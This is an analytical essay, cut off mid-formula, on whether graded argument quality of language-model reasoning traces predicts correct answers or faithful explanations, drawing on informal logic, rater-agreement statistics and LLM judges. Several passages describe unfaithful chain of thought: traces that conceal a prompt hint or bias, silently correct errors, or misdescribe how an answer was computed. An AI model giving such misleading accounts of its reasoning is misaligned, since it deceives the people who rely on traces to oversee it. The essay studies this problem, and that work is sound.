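# Does the argument quality of a model's reasoning trace predict correctness or faithfulness?

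## What argument quality, correctness and faithfulness mean for a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before or with its answer. For example, a typical model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres will write that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, use the Pythagorean theorem to find the hypotenuse of 13, add the three lengths and answer 30. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that traces often improve performance because the model splits a problem into smaller ones and combines the results. A trace also has the form of an argument, with premises, steps and a conclusion, and both people and LLM judges grade it as one. LLM judges are language models that rate or check another model's output.

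Argument quality is how well a text argues for its conclusion, judged on stated criteria. A high grade might indicate that the answer is right, that the text reflects what produced the answer, or only that the text reads well. Which of these matters depends on why someone is grading.

Grading reasoning traces lets a system sample several for a question and keep the best. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for scoring traces, estimates the probability that each candidate's reasoning leads consistently to the correct answer. Grades are also used in training. Process supervision rewards a model for good individual steps instead of the final answer alone, and *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites evidence that this works better in mathematics. Graded traces also help with debugging. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy alone gives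 researchers little idea of what went wrong in a particular solution.

Oversight is the most demanding use of a trace, because a person or a monitoring program reads it to find out what the model relied on. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought by how much they relied on reading traces this way. In 18.6% of the papers, the method depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation, and in another 3.1%, a claim about safety or deployment did. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 fell into one of these two groups. A rating that picks out right answers can be enough for selection, but not for uses that need the trace to be a true account.

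### The criteria of informal logic

The usual criteria for grading arguments come from informal logic, the study of reasoning in public debate, law, medicine and everyday life. Classical logic sets a strict standard. An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Many ordinary arguments are uncertain, and some rest on moral claims that nobody can easily call true or false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* recounts, many systems of informal logic therefore follow Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, whose textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) asks three things of an argument:

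- **Acceptability:** the premises are reasonable to believe.
- **Relevance:** the premises bear on the conclusion.
- **Sufficiency:** the premises together give enough reason for the conclusion.

Hitchcock's (2014) review of Blair's book *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation* lists the fallacies that result from failing each criterion: problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair looked back on the criteria after thirty years and kept them, but in "much-modified roles".

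The philosopher Trudy Govier uses a close variant in her textbook, where an argument is cogent when its premises are acceptable and relevant and provide good grounds, her term for sufficiency. Allen (2013) sets out the details in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*. A statement is positively relevant to another if its truth would count in favour of the other's truth. A premise is acceptable if, for instance, it is common knowledge, a cogent argument supports it, or a reliable witness or proper authority vouches for it. It is unacceptable if common knowledge refutes it, if it contradicts another premise, if it is too vague to test, or if only someone who already held the conclusion would grant it. Acceptability is relative to the audience and depends on whether the person addressed could reasonably accept the premise.

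### The fifteen dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues

Logic, rhetoric and dialectic all have theories of good argument. Rhetoric studies persuasion, and dialectic studies how people with opposing views settle a dispute. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed all three traditions and organized the results into a taxonomy of fifteen dimensions, including overall quality.

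| Main dimension | Definition | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | The premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | The text persuades its audience | Credibility of the author, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | The text helps resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency (it rebuts the objections one can anticipate) |
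| Overall quality | The rater's judgement of the whole | None |

"Local" refers to an argument's premises and conclusion, and "global" to its role in a wider debate. Cogency best fits a trace that solves an arithmetic problem, because there is no opponent to answer and little emotion to appeal to. Reasonableness matters more when the question is contested. In practice, raters find the full list of dimensions hard to use. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) found that their annotators had trouble telling the fifteen dimensions apart. They had annotators score only the three main dimensions and overall quality, and kept the sub-dimensions as guiding questions.

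Cogency and effectiveness are separate ideas, but their scores tend to rise and fall together. When three experts rated 304 texts from debate websites for Wachsmuth and colleagues, their cogency scores correlated more strongly with effectiveness (.81) than with acceptability (.64) or relevance (.61), which are parts of the definition of cogency. Sound reasoning may persuade people, as Aristotle thought, or persuasive writing may raise the scores for logic. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a great deal for reasoning traces.

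### Correctness, validity, plausibility and faithfulness

**Answer correctness**, the simplest of the notions, means that the final answer matches the known right answer. Checking it requires no reading of the trace, only a good answer key, but audits of well-known benchmarks have found wrong labels and ambiguous questions.

**Trace validity** means that every step in a trace is true and follows from what came before. Nwadike and colleagues describe valid steps as locally correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. They want mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and they treat a judge with a rubric as a fallback that yields weaker evidence. This sense of "valid" also requires true premises, so it is closer to the logician's "sound".

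**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to people, and **faithfulness** is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, before reasoning traces were in common use. They warned that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility independently of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. In the taxonomy above, effectiveness is the closest concept to plausibility.

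A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. Researchers have tested at least three different relations and called each one faithfulness.

**The trace causes the answer.** Nwadike and colleagues describe testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same through such changes, the text probably didn't affect it. A step that measurably changes the probability of the final answer is called a consequential step.

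**The trace discloses what influenced the answer.** Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a cue to exam questions. When the cue affected the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chua and Evans say that this measures only one aspect of faithfulness.

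**The trace matches the internal computation.** Barez and colleagues require the trace to give a correct "causal abstraction", a simplified causal model that can omit much detail but keeps the important factors and the relations between them. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how information flows through a model's internal states with how it is gradually expressed in the text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looks for internal concepts that the trace shares with the model's direct answer, then removes them to see whether the answer becomes less likely. Some concepts that causally affected the answer never appeared in the trace's wording.

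A trace can have one of these three properties without the others. For example, a hint in the prompt can influence the trace, and through it the answer, without the trace ever mentioning the hint. A trace might also mention the hint but have no effect on the answer.

Faithfulness scores therefore depend on how faithfulness is measured. An earlier study put DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness at 39%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports 74.8% with one way of classifying traces and 94.8% with another, and treats the three figures as measurements of different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, also concludes that the existing metrics are not interchangeable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read loses information.

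Papers also use these terms in different senses. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a trace "sufficient" when $H(A \mid C)$ is low, meaning that someone who has read the trace $C$ has little uncertainty left about the answer $A$. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, had already used the word in a similar way, for whether the snippets a model picks out as its evidence contain enough signal for its prediction. Neither is sufficiency in Johnson and Blair's sense. For example, the one-line trace "The answer is 20" leaves no uncertainty about the answer but gives no reason to believe it. *FACT-E* also uses "intra-chain faithfulness" to mean the logical dependence and correctness of the steps, in other words trace validity.

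### Four traces for one problem

In an easy word problem, a shop sells notebooks at £4 each, every third notebook is half price, and the model must find the price of six. The answer is £20. Here are four traces a model might write, with marks for cogency on the scale that Wachsmuth and colleagues used, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Trace | Text | Answer | Acceptability | Relevance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
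| Sound | The third and sixth notebooks are half price, so they cost £2 each. The other four cost £4 each. That makes £4 + £16 = £20. | £20, right | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misread | Notebooks after the third are half price. The first three cost £12 and the next three cost £6. That makes £18. | £18, wrong | 1 or 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Muddled | Six notebooks at £4 come to £26. Buying in bulk usually saves money. Two are half price, which takes off £4. That makes £20. | £20, right | 1 | 2 | 1 |
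| Hinted | Word for word the same as the sound trace. The prompt also contained the line "A professor thinks it is £20", and the model took its answer from there. | £20, right | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The trace based on a misread question could get either of two marks for acceptability, depending on whether the rater checks the question. A rater who does will see that the offer applies to every third notebook and give a 1, while a rater who reads only the trace will see an ordinary shop discount and have no reason to object. The reasoning after that premise has no faults. The trace may also be perfectly faithful, if the model did misread the question and then did the sums it wrote down. Nwadike and colleagues make the same general point, that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

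In the muddled trace, £26 less £4 is £22, so the written steps do not lead to the answer of £20. Something outside the text must have produced it. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. In their example, a trace miscalculates a hypotenuse as 16 and some lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment. The muddled trace would lose marks for cogency although its answer is right.

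Suppose the same model that wrote the hinted trace answers £18 when the professor's line is removed. Then the hint determined the original answer, and the trace fails to disclose it. None of the marks in the table reflects this failure. A wrong hint would have been easier to catch than a correct one, because it can leave a visible error in the trace. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem, and a model that copies the 32 into its last step. A rater can spot that error by adding the three numbers.

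These defects also appear in traces when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents justifications that hide a systematic bias and solutions that rely on plainly illogical shortcuts, all in response to naturally worded prompts.

### What the definitions imply

Two consequences follow before anyone runs an experiment.

If all the premises of a trace are true and its inference is valid, the answer is right. That is just what deductive validity means. So a wrong answer always has a false premise or a bad step somewhere behind it, and a rater who could detect every flaw would never give full marks to a trace that ends in one. The converse fails, as the muddled trace shows. Write $V$ for a trace with true premises and valid steps, and $H$ for a high rating. Then

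$$P(\text{right} \mid H) = P(V \mid H) + P(\text{not } V \mid H)\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{not } V, H).$$

Suppose 70% of highly rated traces have no flaws and reach the right answer, and half of the flawed ones reach it too. Highly rated traces are then right 85% of the time. If traces with low ratings are also right 85% of the time, the ratings don't predict correctness.

The weak point is $P(V \mid H)$, because under these criteria raters judge acceptability rather than truth. Wachsmuth and colleagues write that acceptability "replaces truth, which is often unclear". Govier defends the replacement because scientists of past ages reasoned from premises that were reasonable for them but turned out to be false, and she finds it absurd to say that none of their arguments was ever cogent. Allen answers that a theory can use both standards, requiring true premises for a good argument and premises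 the audience is justified in accepting for an argument that is good *relative to an audience*.

Govier's view is attractive as an account of rational persuasion. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is right needs Allen's first notion, but a rating usually measures his second. Sufficiency is looser than validity in the same way, since premises can make a conclusion rational to draw even when it is false.

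The size of the gap between what a rater accepts and what is true depends on the rater and the task. Anyone can redo the notebook sum, so what a rater accepts there is nearly the same as what is true. In a specialist field, the rater may have to take premises on trust. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, note that judging acceptability takes knowledge of the topic, whereas a rater can probably judge how well an argument is arranged from the text alone. Raters who lack that knowledge will be tempted to rely on what they can judge from the text, and they are often the people who most need a reliable rating.

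The second consequence is that no property of the text, including argument quality, can guarantee faithfulness. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation behind it. Two different computations can produce the same text, as in the sound and hinted traces, and any rating of the text alone must then be the same for both.

Barez and colleagues describe a real case of this in arithmetic. An analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals found that it solved 36 + 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which a system that did work that way could also have written.

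Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness. They reasoned that it measures plausibility, and that people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jia and colleagues write that causal necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone".

This argument shows only that a well-argued trace is not guaranteed to be faithful. Well-argued traces might still be faithful more often than poorly argued ones, and only tests that intervene on the model can settle that. Reading a trace can never confirm that it is faithful, though it can sometimes show that it is unfaithful. In the muddled trace, for example, a careful reader can see that the written steps do not yield the written answer.

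Even if argument quality predicted correctness, that would not show that it predicts faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions because they trust the explanations that look better, but the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its outputs.

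### Three hypotheses about ratings

Suppose that raters, human or machine, give some traces high marks for argument quality. Three hypotheses say what the marks track.

If ratings track correctness, highly rated traces should end in right answers more often than poorly rated ones. The fair test is a within-question comparison, which holds difficulty fixed by comparing several traces for the same question. Easy questions may well produce both right answers and tidy traces, so in a comparison across questions, an effect of difficulty would look like an effect of quality.

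If ratings of argument quality predict faithfulness, highly rated traces should contain more steps that affect the answer, disclose hints and biases more often, or correspond better to the model's internal states. These are different relations, so the hypothesis could hold for one and fail for the others.

Ratings may track *persuasive surface form*, meaning features such as fluency, structure and a confident tone that raise ratings without improving the content. If so, rewriting a trace in a smoother style without changing its claims should raise its ratings. Work on human arguments gives this idea some support. Wachsmuth and Werner trained a simple statistical model to predict the average overall quality score that three experts gave each argument on a three-point scale. Always guessing the mean score was off by 0.45 points. A model that used only measures of length was off by 0.36, about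 the same as one that used every text feature they tried. Longer arguments may be better, and Wachsmuth and Werner accept that quality takes some words, but they read the result as a bias in the corpus that puts the validity of its scores in question.

More than one of the hypotheses can be true, and the mix may differ between a school sum and a moral dilemma.

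## How far raters agree about argument quality

A rating of a trace can predict correctness or faithfulness only if it reflects the trace and not just the rater's habits. Researchers check this by having several people rate the same texts independently and seeing how often their ratings match. Most of this work uses arguments that people wrote, such as posts on debate websites.

### Kappa and alpha

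Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them uses each mark, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two expert annotators read 180 pairs of legal arguments and picked the one in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%. If both experts chose each side about half the time, chance would give about 90 agreements, and kappa would be roughly 10/90, or 0.11.

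Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and copes with missing ratings. It compares the disagreement that raters actually show, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

On an ordered scale, ratings of 1 and 3 count as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. As with kappa, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

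Raters can agree often and still have a low alpha. The three experts in the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues gave identical marks for global sufficiency to 44.7% of the texts, the highest share for any of the fifteen dimensions. Yet alpha was only 0.27, even for the two experts who agreed most. Few of the texts rebutted any objection, so the majority mark was 1, the lowest possible, for 231 of the 304. Experts who gave 1s out of habit would therefore have agreed much of the time.

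### Experts and crowd workers on the same arguments

Before the main annotation, seven of the paper's authors tried out all fifteen dimensions on 20 online comments, guided only by short definitions. Alpha was 0.22 or lower on every dimension. They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, and three of them then rated the debate texts from 1 to 3. This time alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

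Those figures are for the pair of experts who agreed most on each dimension. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) reports lower alphas for all three experts together: 0.44 for overall quality, 0.38 for cogency and 0.27 for local sufficiency. The lowest alpha was 0.17, for both global sufficiency and appropriateness of style.

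Wachsmuth and colleagues defend their corpus by pointing out that at least two of the three experts gave the same mark to between 87.5% and 98% of the texts, depending on the dimension. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if three people each picked one of three marks at random, at least two of them would match 78% of the time.

The experts' marks aren't arbitrary, though, since they tended to agree with crowd workers' judgments. A follow-up, *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), compared the experts' overall scores with existing crowd judgments of which argument was more convincing in 736 pairs of these arguments. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.64.

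The follow-up also repeated the expert annotation with 102 crowd workers, collecting ten ratings per argument on every dimension. Alpha between the average crowd score and the average expert score was 0.43 for overall quality, 0.27 for cogency and −0.17 for global sufficiency. The researchers concluded that the crowd did almost as well as the experts, but average scores don't show how much the workers disagreed with each other. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues later computed alpha among the individual workers and found 0.14 for overall quality and 0.10 for cogency (*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, 2025).

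Averaging five workers' ratings also gave unstable scores. When the researchers split the ten ratings into two groups of five, agreement with the experts' cogency scores was 0.38 for one group's averages and 0.05 for the other's.

### Simpler tasks and a narrower domain

One remedy for low agreement is to ask annotators for fewer scores. The Grammarly Argument Quality Corpus (GAQCorpus) contains 5,285 arguments from debate forums, a question-and-answer site and restaurant reviews, and its annotators gave four scores instead of fifteen. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, tested this design on 200 of the original debate texts. Alpha between crowd and expert averages rose from 0.27 to 0.46 for cogency and from 0.43 to 0.55 for overall quality.

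Individual raters still disagreed. In pilot studies, trained linguists reached alphas between 0.16 and 0.41, depending on the dimension and the type of text. Lauscher and colleagues describe a post that claims to defend censorship but seems to be mocking it. A rater who reads it as satire is judging a different argument from one who reads it literally, and three linguists rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5.

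Raters agreed no more when they answered a single everyday question. Gretz and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument unchanged in a speech. According to Ng and colleagues, the average kappa was 0.12, and in a check of 100 of the arguments, the resulting scores correlated most with effectiveness.

Much higher agreement is possible. Sanei, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *What Pulls the Strings?*, report an average kappa of 0.77 across the same sub-dimensions, on the same three-level scale. So the criteria themselves don't rule out agreement. Several other things differed:

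- All the texts were about one subject, the usability of five open-source programs for coding and data science.
- Two of the researchers first worked through 25 discussions and wrote down what high, medium and low meant for this kind of post.
- The second coder came from the same project and had already worked on an earlier stage of the analysis.
- The comparison covered 61 discussions and only two people.

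The study changed all of this at once, so it can't show which difference mattered most. It was probably the codebook, which settles many of the choices that crowd workers had to make for themselves. But two coders who follow the same rule will agree even if the rule is poor. A kappa of 0.77 means that a second trained coder would probably give the same mark, but it doesn't show whether the mark predicts anything else.

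### Language models as raters

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, to rate the arguments that Wachsmuth's experts had rated. The prompts contained either the experts' definitions or a simplified version written for students, and some also asked the model to explain its score. They ran each prompt at least three times and treated each run as a separate annotator.

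Alpha between runs was 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5. For PaLM 2, it was about 0.98 without explanations and below 0.8 with them. The experts' overall alpha was 0.40, and the paper concludes that the models were more consistent than people. This comparison is unfair because three runs of one model resemble one person answering three times, whereas the experts were three different people. The paper acknowledges that nobody has shown that repeated runs can substitute for different annotators.

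To measure how well the models agreed with people, the researchers kept only the arguments to which all three human raters gave the same mark. This left 53 to 136 texts per dimension for the experts, presumably the easier ones. PaLM 2's highest alpha on these texts was 0.71, for appropriateness and global relevance. GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local and global sufficiency, so at least this model was a poor judge of whether an argument gives enough reasons.

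Adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the three expert ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50, while adding just one lowered it to 0.37. The paper presents the increase as a benefit of using models as extra annotators, but PaLM 2 nearly always gives the same argument the same rating, so its five ratings will agree with each other whether or not they are right.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with twelve open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Command-R families. Each model compared 13,952 pairs of debate arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, answering A, B or tie. The researchers used these choices to rank the arguments with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength $\gamma$ such that argument $i$ beats argument $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$.

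The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, produced rankings that correlated with the human ones at about 0.48 (Spearman). It chose the same label as the crowd worker for 53% of the pairs, compared with about 47% for always giving the most common human label. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.49 for this model, but the percentages are a safer guide, because random guessing scores 0.29 on the same measure and should score near zero if the measure corrects for chance.

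Prompting the models to consider acceptability, relevance and sufficiency didn't reliably help. It made almost no difference for the best model, and for the smallest Llama the correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Labels were again stable, changing between runs in fewer than 8% of cases.

These models were all at least a year old when the study appeared, so stronger ones may do better. The human labels also limit the result, because only one crowd worker judged each pair. Even a model that judged every argument perfectly would disagree with that worker whenever the worker made a mistake.

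### Disagreement as information

Romberg and colleagues, who reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality, argue that low agreement isn't always a defect, because several assessments of the same argument can be valid. In their view, how good an argument seems depends partly on the reader's values and experience, so averaging ratings or taking a majority vote can erase a legitimate minority view. They also criticize the exclusion of annotators who disagreed with their peers, which they found in three datasets. Only 24 of the datasets came with the individual ratings needed to study such differences.

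Their own test compares students' and experts' ratings of the 304 debate arguments. For overall quality, the students' mean score for an argument differed from the experts' by an average of 0.69 points on the three-point scale. Always guessing the experts' average, as Wachsmuth and Werner's baseline does, is off by only 0.45 points. A model that had learned the students' ratings perfectly would therefore predict the experts' ratings less accurately than that constant guess. Part of the gap arises because students gave high marks more often, as Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found, but Romberg and colleagues also found almost no relation between how the two groups ranked the arguments.

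The perspectivist view seems right for effectiveness. Whether a text persuades depends on its audience, so there may be no single true score.

Correctness, by contrast, doesn't depend on the reader. The six notebooks in the earlier example cost £20, so if raters disagree about the line "Six notebooks at £4 come to £26", those who accept it are wrong. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader either, because it is a fact about the model. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can come from annotation errors and ambiguous texts as well as from perspective, but they don't estimate how much comes from each. They take the low agreement among the taxonomy's own designers as a sign that much of the disagreement is real subjectivity. That is plausible for emotional appeal in a debate post, but if raters disagreed as much about a step in a proof, it would be more likely that some of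 them hadn't checked it.

When ratings are used to predict correctness, disagreement among raters is mostly noise, even if some of it would be worth keeping for other purposes.

### What noise does to prediction

Noise puts a limit on how well ratings can predict anything. Suppose that a rating $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$, which is what raters would give on average, and an error $E$ that is unrelated to $T$. The reliability of the rating is the share of its variance that comes from the true score:

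$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

Let $Y$ be the thing to predict, such as whether the answer is right. If the error is unrelated to $Y$ too, then $X$ and $T$ have the same covariance with $Y$. But $X$ varies more, so its correlation with $Y$ is smaller:

$$\operatorname{corr}(X,Y) = \sqrt{\rho}\,\operatorname{corr}(T,Y) \le \sqrt{\rho}.$$

Averaging several raters helps because their errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters:

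$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With alpha standing in for reliability, the agreement figures above give these ceilings:

| Ratings of the debate arguments | Alpha | Highest correlation, one rater | Highest correlation, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal, the two experts who agreed most | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Overall quality, the two experts who agreed most | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
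| Cogency, all three experts | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Overall quality, all three experts | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Overall quality, crowd workers | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

If true overall quality correlated with correctness at 0.5, a study that used one crowd worker per trace would find a correlation of about 0.19, and one that averaged three experts' ratings would find about 0.42. A weak correlation may therefore reflect unreliable ratings, and it is hard to interpret when the study doesn't report how far its raters agreed.

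The ceilings are approximate. Alpha measures agreement and equals reliability only under simplifying assumptions. For example, alpha is lower when one rater is consistently stricter than another, but strictness alone wouldn't weaken the correlation between one rater's ratings and correctness. Correctness is also binary while ratings are graded, which usually keeps the attainable correlation below the figures in the table.

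The assumptions about error matter more. If all the raters prefer longer texts, they will agree, and their shared preference will count as part of the true score. Alpha will then be high and the ceiling will look high too, although the ratings may predict nothing. Wachsmuth and Werner found a length bias in the expert scores, so this is a real possibility.

One rater can also beat the ceiling. Suppose two raters skim a trace and a third redoes the arithmetic. The third will often disagree with the others, which lowers alpha, yet that person's marks may predict correctness very well. The disagreement then counts as error in the formula even though it is related to $Y$. Wachsmuth and Werner found that, on five of the fifteen dimensions in the expert corpus, one expert strayed further from the majority score than their simple text-based model did. Agreement data can't show whether such a person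 is careless or unusually careful, but researchers with an answer key can check each rater's marks against it.

### From debate posts to reasoning traces

The agreement figures come from short texts written for readers, such as the arguments in GAQCorpus, which are 70 to 200 words long. A reasoning model's trace can run to thousands of words and may contain several abandoned attempts. The definitions do not specify whether a false premise in an abandoned attempt should lower the acceptability score. Two raters could check every step correctly and still give different scores if one grades the whole trace and the other grades only the final derivation.

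Sanei and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. Of 1,095 posts and comments that contained an argument, 403 contained more than one, and the researchers had to pick a dominant argument in each. Raters of traces need a similar rule for choosing what to rate, and it should depend on their purpose. The final derivation may be enough to judge whether the answer is right, but a rater who wants to know how the model reached it has more reason to read the abandoned attempts.

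Traces also lack an audience. Wachsmuth and colleagues define their dimensions for "an author who argues about an issue to a target audience", and acceptability and effectiveness both refer to that audience. The guiding questions in GAQCorpus include whether the author is qualified to make the argument and whether the delivery suits an online forum. A rater has no obvious way to answer either question about a model's trace and would have to imagine an audience, perhaps an examiner or a fellow student. Raters who imagined different audiences would give different scores.

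Restaurant reviews, like reasoning traces, rarely state a claim, so Ng and colleagues treated the star rating as the claim and asked how well the review supported it. A trace's final answer can serve as its claim in the same way. In the pilots, the linguists agreed more about cogency on reviews (0.41) than on debates (0.22) or answers to questions (0.16). A fixed claim may have helped, but the pilot had only 50 reviews, and agreement about their effectiveness was just 0.19.

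Some sources of disagreement about debate posts, such as irony and politics, should be mostly absent from a trace that solves an equation, and raters can check its steps. Raters may well agree more about cogency in mathematics than in debate posts, provided that they know enough mathematics and take the time.

Comparing traces for the same question, however, tends to lower reliability, which depends on how much the texts differ in quality as well as on how careful the raters are. Wachsmuth and colleagues deliberately chose both highly ranked and weaker arguments for each issue. Several traces that one model writes for one question may be much more alike. If a rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the variance in true quality halves while the error variance stays the same, reliability falls to 0.33. The legal experts who agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs were making a similar comparison, between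 arguments that different language models had written for the same side of the same case.

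## Argument structure scores compared with benchmark accuracy

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) avoids noisy human ratings by computing a score from the structure of the argument in a reasoning trace. A small classifier labels each sentence's role in the argument, and a fixed formula turns the labels into a score from 0 to 1. Over 39 benchmarks, models' average scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.74, and Kim and Yang conclude that "logically sound reasoning leads to higher-quality answers". But much of that correlation could arise because models hesitate more on hard questions.

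### Toulmin's model of argument

Six of the eight labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) held that formal logic has little bearing on how people assess everyday arguments. As Hitchcock and Verheij recount in *Introduction* (2006), the opening chapter of a collection on his model, Toulmin pictured someone defending a claim against a challenger. Each new challenge calls for another part of the argument. His own example concerns a man called Harry:

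| Role | What it does | Toulmin's example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Harry is a British subject |
| Data, or grounds | Answers "What have you got to go on?" | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Warrant | Answers "How do you get there?" | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | The relevant statutes |
| Qualifier | Gives the strength of the claim | Presumably |
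| Rebuttal | Names the exceptions | Unless both his parents were aliens |

*TRACE* (2026), an unrelated paper of the same name about auditing AI agents, uses the same example and adds that a deductively valid argument has no real qualifier or rebuttal. A correct solution to an equation therefore needs fewer of these parts than a legal opinion.

Toulmin's roles describe what a sentence does in an argument, so a false sentence can serve as data just as a true one can. *GroundWork* (2026) uses Toulmin's model to represent both human and AI reasoning, and it separates the roles so that a reader can accept the evidence and still question the warrant. After identifying a warrant, the reader still has to assess it.

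Toulmin was also interested in how people justify an opinion rather than how they arrive at it. Reasoning traces usually contain both, so Kim and Yang add two labels based on psychologist John Flavell's theory of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *Monitoring* covers sentences that track progress or flag a mistake, and *evaluation* covers sentences that assess whether the reasoning is right.

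### From sentences to a score

The classifier is DeBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned on about 100,000 sentences that larger models had labelled. It can give a sentence several labels or none. To check it, three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.672, far above most agreement figures for argument quality, probably because it is easier to identify what a sentence does than to judge how good it is.

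Against these human labels, the classifier had a macro F1 of 0.666. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the human labels it finds), and macro F1 is the unweighted average over the eight labels. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not, so the closeness of 0.666 to the kappa of 0.672 doesn't justify Kim and Yang's inference that most of the remaining errors reflect ambiguous sentences.

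The classifier also identified some parts of an argument better than others. F1 was 0.821 for qualifiers, which are identifiable by words such as "likely", but only 0.547 for warrants, which link evidence to a conclusion. Hitchcock and Verheij mention that students of speech communication also find it very hard to tell warrants from data.

The final score is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C.$$

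State validity, $V$, measures how closely each sentence's labels match an allowed set, averaged over all the sentences. Kim and Yang allow these sets: claim, data, warrant, backing or evaluation alone, and five pairs such as data with warrant. Each sentence's score is the Jaccard similarity between its labels and the closest allowed set, which is the number of labels they share divided by the number that appear in either. A sentence labeled only as a claim scores 1, and a hedged claim, labeled as both claim and qualifier, scores 1/2. A sentence labeled only as a qualifier, a rebuttal or monitoring scores 0, as does one with no label, such as "Hmm."

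Transition coherence, $C$, depends on which labels follow which. Some transitions count as good, such as warrant to claim, and some as bad, such as monitoring to qualifier. The rest are neutral. If a trace has $G$ good transitions and $B$ bad ones out of $N$, then

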